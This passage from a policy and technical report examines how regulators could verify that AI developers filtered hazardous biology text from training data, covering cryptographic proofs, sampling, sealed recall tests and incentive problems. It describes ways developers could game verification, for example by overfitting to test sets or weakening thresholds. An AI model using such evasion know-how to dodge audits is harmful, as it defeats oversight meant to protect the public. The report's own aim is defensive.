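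Other methods accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets a tolerance for each operation in the network, and *DiFR* (2025) uses statistical comparison when the two sides have different hardware. A hazard filter allows a simpler method, because only documents that score near the threshold can get a different result. If tests show that scores never differ by more than 0.0001, a developer with a threshold of 0.0105 can remove everything that scores 0.0104 or more, losing only a few extra documents. An auditor's rerun would then score every retained document below 0.0105.

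### Cost, trust and the simplest filters

The costs below are for O'Brien and colleagues' web corpus.

| Method | Cost for a neural classifier | Cost for a blocklist | What the verifier trusts | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | 148,000 H100-hours | 3,000–6,000 server-hours | The cryptography | Nothing above the threshold |
| Proof of 30,000 documents | 11 H100-hours | 15–30 server-minutes | The cryptography and the random draw | Probably a few thousand documents |
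| Trusted hardware | 90–860 extra GPU-hours | Under 300 processor-hours | The manufacturers and whoever holds the machine | Anything, if someone extracts a key |
| Full rerun by an auditor | 200–2,880 GPU-hours | Little more than reading the text | The auditor | Nothing above the threshold |

All four methods still need evidence that training used the committed documents.

With sampling, proving that a blocklist ran still takes far less compute, in percentage terms, than proving that a neural classifier ran, but the difference is about 11 hours on one chip. With trusted hardware or a rerun, the compute needed for the proof scales with the compute needed to run the filter, which is already small compared with training. Simple filters are still slightly more convenient to check, because an auditor can rerun a blocklist or a whole-number fastText table on any computer and get exactly the same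 answer, without knowing the developer's chip or batch size.

Xia and colleagues prefer cryptographic proofs to trusted hardware because the proofs don't depend on a chip maker, but a developer can use both. A secure processor could attest to the filter's run on every document, and the developer could also prove the run on a random sample of 30,000 documents from the same Merkle tree, using the same whole-number version of the classifier. A developer with a stolen signing key could then no longer skip the filter altogether, because the sample would expose it. To slip in 1,000 virology papers, the developer would have to break the hardware, and the sample would have to miss all of them. The two checks together would add at most about 900 hours, less than 1 percent of the time needed for a full proof.

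## Whether a demand for proof would lead to weaker filters

A demand for proof would probably lead some developers to choose weaker filters if the verifier required a proof for every document and accepted any filter the developer named. Letting developers prove a random sample would remove most of the financial reason to choose a blocklist, and a recall requirement would stop them from getting credit for a poor one. Proving cost is only part of the problem, though, because a developer can also weaken a filter by raising its threshold or training it on worse labels, neither of which changes how long each document takes to prove.

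### The case for expecting weaker filters

The argument that proof takes too much compute is strongest for large commercial models. Reflection pretrained Beam, its open-weight model, on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. At 940 tokens per second, proving that a classifier the size of ModernBERT-Large had scored all of them would take about 7 million H100-hours. Pretraining used 6,144 newer chips for about 22 days, or 3.2 million chip-hours. Few companies would accept a proof that uses more chip-hours than the training run. A blocklist proof would take perhaps 140,000 to 290,000 server-hours, so it would look like the obvious alternative.

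Suppose a regulator lets developers publish a model's weights if they can prove that they filtered its training data. One company runs a good neural classifier but can't afford to prove it. Another proves that it ran a blocklist of 200 words. Only the company with the blocklist gets permission, although its model may contain much more information about weapons. The company with the classifier has a reason to move its engineers from improving labels to building a proof for a simpler filter.

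Once the regulator has accepted a company's 200-word list, the company has little reason to add words that would flag more documents. It can truthfully tell customers that its filter meets the legal standard. Customers can't see which company filtered better, so competitors who copy the short list lose no business.

### Rewarding the work that can be measured

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores will drill the basic skills that the tests cover. If this takes time away from teaching pupils to think and write, the pupils may end up worse off.

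Let B<sub>1</sub> be the value of one more unit of measured work and B<sub>2</sub> the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. Let d be the amount of unmeasured work that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If the measurement is exact, their formula for the best reward per unit of measured work reduces to

B<sub>1</sub> − B<sub>2</sub> × d

Here the measured work is proving that a filter ran, and the unmeasured work is making the filter better. Suppose, for illustration, that B<sub>1</sub> is 1 and B<sub>2</sub> is 3.

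| Filter improvement lost per unit of proving, d | Best reward for proving |
|---|---|
| −0.2 (proving also helps the filter) | 1.6 |
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 |

If d is 0.5, the regulator would do better to discourage proofs. So the disagreement is largely about how much proving takes away from filtering.

If the developer has to prove the same filter it runs, d could be large, because a bigger classifier makes every proof slower. If it can prove one filter and run another, the two hardly compete for computing time, though they still compete for engineers. Some of the engineering helps both, since a developer who has to commit to its documents and retest its classifier after rounding may find mistakes it would otherwise have missed. Nobody has measured d for hazard filters, and it probably differs between companies.

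Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why homeowners rarely offer a builder a bonus for finishing a remodel on time. The owner can measure the delay but not the builder's care, and a builder who rushes may do careless work. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus. This holds only if the builder is willing to do some careful work without a reward.

If proof were demanded, a developer who already filters well might cut back on filtering to free up resources for proofs. A developer who would otherwise not filter at all can only improve, since even a mediocre blocklist is better than nothing. The effect on the whole industry would therefore depend on how many developers there are of each sort.

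This is a theoretical result, and the evidence for it is indirect. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics companies tend to employ their own salespeople where individual sales are hard to measure, and that fast-food chains give franchise owners strong incentives and salaried managers almost none. Both patterns fit the model, but neither involves a company choosing how to satisfy a regulator.

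Holmstrom and Milgrom also find in their model that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else. A regulator could similarly pay an independent laboratory to build the hazard filter and require developers only to run it and prove that they did. Developers could not then choose a worse filter to reduce the cost of proof. The laboratory would still need a reason to do good work, and its filter would have to suit many different corpora.

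### Counting launchers instead of warheads

In nuclear arms control, negotiators have set limits on what they could observe. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their land-based missile silos, at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and to cap the launch tubes on their submarines. The agreement did not limit warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, so both sides could still put several on each missile.

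Satellites, rather than inspectors on the ground, checked compliance with SALT I (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). A satellite can photograph a silo, but it can't count the warheads on the missile inside. In *The START Proposal*, Lowenthal (1982) wrote that negotiators chose to limit launchers partly because of what each side could monitor. An American who took part in the next round, SALT II, later concluded that the negotiators had been counting the wrong things. He recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviets kept adding warheads and making them more accurate while the talks dealt with launchers.

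The agreement to count launchers left the growth in warheads unchecked, but didn't start it. The United States was already fitting its missiles with multiple warheads during the first talks, as FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) records, and it had not added any missiles since 1967. Similarly, a regulator who accepted proofs for blocklists might find that developers' filters were poor, even though the proofs hadn't caused the problem.

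SALT II tried to fix the problem by counting each missile of a given type as carrying the largest number of warheads that its owner had tested on it. The American Minuteman III had been tested with seven but reportedly carried three, so 550 of these missiles held 1,650 warheads but would have counted as 3,850. Lowenthal pointed out that if the next treaty limited warheads by the same rule, each side would have an incentive to load every missile fully, because it would count as fully loaded anyway.

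A regulator could make the same mistake with filters. If it assumes that developers who prove they ran a blocklist ran nothing else, those developers gain nothing by also running a classifier. To avoid this, the regulator would have to give some credit for the classifier on weaker evidence, such as an auditor's visit or a signed statement from a secure processor.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes how later treaties between the two countries added data exchanges and on-site inspections. In the first 11 months of the New START treaty, which came into force in 2011, American inspectors made 16 visits and Russian inspectors made 17. These additions let the governments check more of what they cared about, and the equivalent for hazard filters would be to measure recall.

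### Why a developer might keep a strong filter

The easiest way for a developer to keep a strong filter is to run it without proving that it ran. Removing extra data leaves the proved claim true and takes little computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that running their classifier on both phases of the training data used about 0.25 percent of the computation that went into training the model. Generating and labelling examples with larger language models took more than twice as much computation as running the classifier. Most of the computation behind a good filter therefore goes into work that the developer would not have to prove, and whose results it can reuse.

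This only helps if the developer wants a strong filter for its own reasons. A company that publishes its weights has good reason to want one, because it can't take the weights back if somebody uses the model to plan an attack. A company whose model runs on its own servers and can search the web has less reason, because filtering doesn't stop the model from using hazardous text it finds online. Such a company may prefer to spend the money on monitoring its users. Fear of bad publicity might also motivate a developer, but only if outsiders could eventually discover that its filter had been weak.

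A developer can also use a simple filter and make it strict. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist worked about as well alone as with the classifier, but it discarded about one in twelve pretraining documents, most of them probably harmless. The argument for a strict, simple filter is more convincing for virology, which has distinctive names, than for subjects that people discuss in ordinary words.

Strict filtering of whole documents may still be much less effective than filtering individual tokens. Rathi and Radford compared the two by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For models of 1.8 billion parameters, filtering documents made training on medicine about 30 times less efficient, while removing tokens made it more than 7,000 times less efficient. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

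That result suggests another way, unrelated to blocklists, that a demand for proof could weaken filters. The usual claim, that every retained document scores below a threshold, suits a filter that removes whole documents. To prove that a token filter ran, the developer would have to prove a neural classifier's scores throughout the corpus, because almost any document may contain a few tokens that the filter has to hide. If the regulator only accepted proofs about whole documents, or if token-level proofs cost too much, developers might give up token filtering even though it works better. The experiments used medical text and fairly small models, so token filtering's advantage could be smaller for a real hazard filter.

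Faster provers should reduce the pressure to choose a simple filter. The best published proving times for large models fell about fortyfold between 2024 and November 2026, and further improvement seems likely. But someone still has to adapt those provers to hazard classifiers, and a larger corpus could cancel the speed-up. Beam's corpus has about 48 times as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues', which would be enough to cancel a fortyfold gain.

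Sampling is a more dependable answer because the compute it requires doesn't grow with the corpus. Proving that the filter ran on 30,000 documents of the same average length would take about 11 H100-hours for Beam, the same as for the smaller model. Saving 11 H100-hours would hardly justify a weaker filter. The regulator has to accept that a sample of this size may miss a few thousand bad documents, and has to prevent the developer from choosing the sample. If it can't accept those misses, proving that a classifier ran will again take far more compute than proving that a blocklist did.

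### Weakening a filter without changing the cost of proof

O'Brien and colleagues ran the same classifier on their annealing data at two thresholds. The filter removed 4.96 percent of the 89 million documents at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02 percent at 0.5. The table uses the earlier estimate of 940 tokens per second and assumes all flagged documents are of average length.

| Threshold | Documents removed | Flagged documents kept | Proving time per document | Total proving time |
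|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0105 | 4.4 million | 3.9 million | 1.3 seconds | 1,400 H100-hours |
| 0.5 | 1.8 million | 6.5 million | 1.3 seconds | 2,300 H100-hours |

Raising the threshold lets another 2.6 million documents into the training data. Each document takes the same time to prove, so the extra documents add 900 hours to the total. A developer would raise the threshold to keep more scientific text, not to reduce proving time, and might consider the extra hours worthwhile.

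The amount of harm the higher threshold does is unknown. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, between about 27,000 and 1.3 million of the 2.6 million documents would be hazardous, a range too wide to be much help. O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained with the 0.5 threshold in both phases but did not report its scores on hazardous biology. Anyone can download the model and run the questions, which would be an inexpensive way to find out how much this kind of weakening matters.

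The developer's other choices can be just as harmful. A classifier trained on careless labels takes as long to prove as one of the same size trained on expert labels. Averaging the scores of a document's chunks takes about as long to prove as using the highest score, but catches less. If somebody replaces "levain" with "butter" in a blocklist, the list still has the same number of terms, so it takes about as long to prove.

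Some kinds of weakening do leave visible signs. A verifier can use the figures in the middle column, which come from O'Brien and colleagues, for comparison.

| Sign | Figure for comparison | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter blocklist | 6,178 terms | The developer deleted terms such as "bioinformatics" |
| More terms needed to flag a document | 2 | The documents are longer |
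| Higher threshold | 0.0105 | A new classifier gives higher scores to all text |
| Fewer documents flagged | 8.42% in pretraining, 9.36% in annealing | The corpus contains less science |
| Fewer documents removed | 4.96% in annealing | An earlier cleaning step removed them |

A single figure is weak evidence that a filter was weakened, because each figure has an innocent explanation. A sudden change between two versions of a filter is more suspicious, especially if several figures change at once. The share of documents removed is also hard to check, since the usual commitment covers only the documents that the developer kept. Even if the developer also committed to the unfiltered corpus, it could still inflate that share by adding millions of spam pages that the filter was certain to remove.

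A verifier who has the filter can avoid many of these problems by running the old and new versions of the filter on the same public text, such as O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining corpus. In a random sample of 100,000 documents from that corpus, their blocklist should flag about 8,420, give or take 180. If a revised list flagged only 7,000 documents in the same sample, the difference could not be due to chance or to a change in the developer's corpus. The verifier could then read some of the documents that the new version had stopped flagging.

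Even this comparison can't establish that the filter catches hazardous text. The list with "butter" might flag more documents than the original, nearly all of them harmless recipes. To test that the filter catches hazardous text, the verifier needs a collection of documents that experts have already identified as hazardous.

### Proving recall on a sealed test set

A sealed test set is a collection of labelled documents that the developer can't see until it has fixed its filter. If the verifier is allowed to hold the filter, it can simply run it on the test documents, and no proof is necessary. If the developer keeps the filter secret, the test could work as follows:

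1. The developer publishes a commitment C<sub>F</sub> to the filter, including its threshold t and its rules for dividing documents.
2. An independent body gives the developer n hazardous documents that it has kept secret until then.
3. The developer runs the filter on them and proves how many it flagged.
4. The verifier checks that the proof for the training data uses the same C<sub>F</sub> and t.

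The claim to be proved is this:

> The prover knows a filter F such that Commit(F) = C<sub>F</sub> and F(x<sub>j</sub>) ≥ t for at least m of the test documents x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>.

The filter's recall on the test set is then at least m/n. A developer could reach 100 percent by flagging everything, but then no document would pass the filter and the developer would have nothing to train on. The claim about the training data therefore already prevents the most obvious way to cheat. A test on harmless documents would help the developer more than the verifier, because the developer wants to avoid losing good text.

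The proof takes little time because it covers only the test documents. At 940 tokens per second, a test of 1,000 documents with 2,540 tokens each would take about 45 minutes on one H100, however many trillions of tokens the developer trained on. Xia and colleagues describe a similar saving in proofs about training, where a developer can prove that a finished model reaches a stated score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the work does not grow with the number of training steps. If the filter catches 950 of the 1,000 test documents, the margin of error on its measured catch rate is about 1.4 percentage points.

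Researchers have also proved facts about a model's quality in other settings. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves, without revealing a decision tree or its data, that the developer trained the tree under fairness constraints. A decision tree is a model that sorts cases through a series of simple tests. A recall proof for a hazard filter would be simpler in one respect, because it wouldn't have to cover how the developer trained the classifier.

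Finding the test documents would take more effort than proving the result, because experts have to collect and label hazardous text. A realistic collection would be dangerous if it leaked. A government laboratory could hold it and might require developers to take the test there.

### How a developer could overfit to the test

The crudest way for a developer to pass is to see the documents early and put their text into an n-gram filter, which would flag all of them and almost nothing else. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar case, in which a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina was caught in 1989 giving her geography pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Requiring the commitment before the developer sees the documents prevents this kind of cheating, as long as nobody leaks them and the independent body never reuses them.

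A developer who learns only its score can still gain by trying many filters. Suppose the pass mark is 95 percent and the filter's true recall is 90 percent. On a test of 100 documents, the filter has a 6 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits 20 versions that make independent mistakes, the chance that at least one passes is about 69 percent. Real versions of one filter make similar mistakes, so the true chance would be lower. On a test of 1,000 documents, the chance of a lucky pass would be less than one in a million even after 20 attempts. A large test makes lucky passes unlikely, but a limit on attempts is still useful because a developer can use each score to guide the next version.

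A harder problem is that a filter can do well on a test because the test is too narrow. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98 percent of scientific papers and their rewrites, but nobody knows how much hazardous web text it misses. A developer who expects a test full of virology papers will train its classifier on them, perhaps in good faith, and the classifier might still miss forum posts, translated manuals and badly scanned books. The independent body should therefore draw its tests from many kinds of text and change the mixture each time.

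Artificial test documents can also be gamed. If a language model wrote them, they may share a recognisable style, and a classifier could learn to flag the style instead of the hazard. A dishonest developer could train for this deliberately. Including harmless documents written by the same model would expose the trick, because the classifier would flag those too.

The closest precedent for outside checking is the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. After a year of testing Claude for dangerous knowledge, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the agency was allowed to share. Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the agency, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. A government body and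 a developer could therefore test a classifier together without either revealing all its secrets.

However, Anthropic wrote the test prompts and improved the classifier after seeing the results, so the reported detection rate of 94.8 percent may be too high for unfamiliar text. The classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but once Anthropic deployed it, it flagged harmless discussions of news from the Middle East. It also flagged some deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but a handful of such cases can't establish how often the classifier misses dangerous conversations.

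A proof of recall would be similarly limited. *zkLLMPoT*, whose certificates report a model's score on text chosen by an auditor, warns against treating such a certificate as a general guarantee of safety. A filter with a proved recall of 95 percent catches about 95 percent of documents like those in the test, so a regulator would have to judge how closely the test documents resemble those that could help someone build a weapon.

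### Rules and disclosure by December 2026

No developer appears to have offered a cryptographic proof that it ran a hazard filter on its training data. FlashProve is a step toward one, but it proves only which model wrote a reply. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that work on proofs of training is only beginning to produce prototypes, and it describes proofs of where a model's data came from as a longer-term goal.

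The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires most developers of general-purpose models to document how they curated their training data, including any filtering, and to give regulators the document on request. A written description is much weaker than a proof. It is unclear whether any law or code of practice in force by December 2026 requires more, but a developer ordered to prove that it used a neural hazard filter would have had no ready-made system for doing so.

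Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap, and recent documents can be as vague as those O'Brien and colleagues reviewed in 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the median time to resume training after a failure (9.7 minutes) and the share of one fine-tuning dataset that concerned safety (1.6 percent), but its paragraph on safety filtering gives no threshold and no count of removed documents. Reflection still published the model's weights, after judging that Beam did not materially increase the risk from biological or chemical weapons compared with similar open models.

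Developers could disclose much more without publishing anything dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code and models, along with the size of the blocklist, a sample of 100 terms, the classifier's threshold and the share of documents that each setting removed. They withheld the removed documents as a precaution. A commercial developer could publish the same figures without waiting for a faster prover. Outsiders would still have to trust the figures, but they could notice if the next model's filter had a shorter blocklist or a higher threshold.
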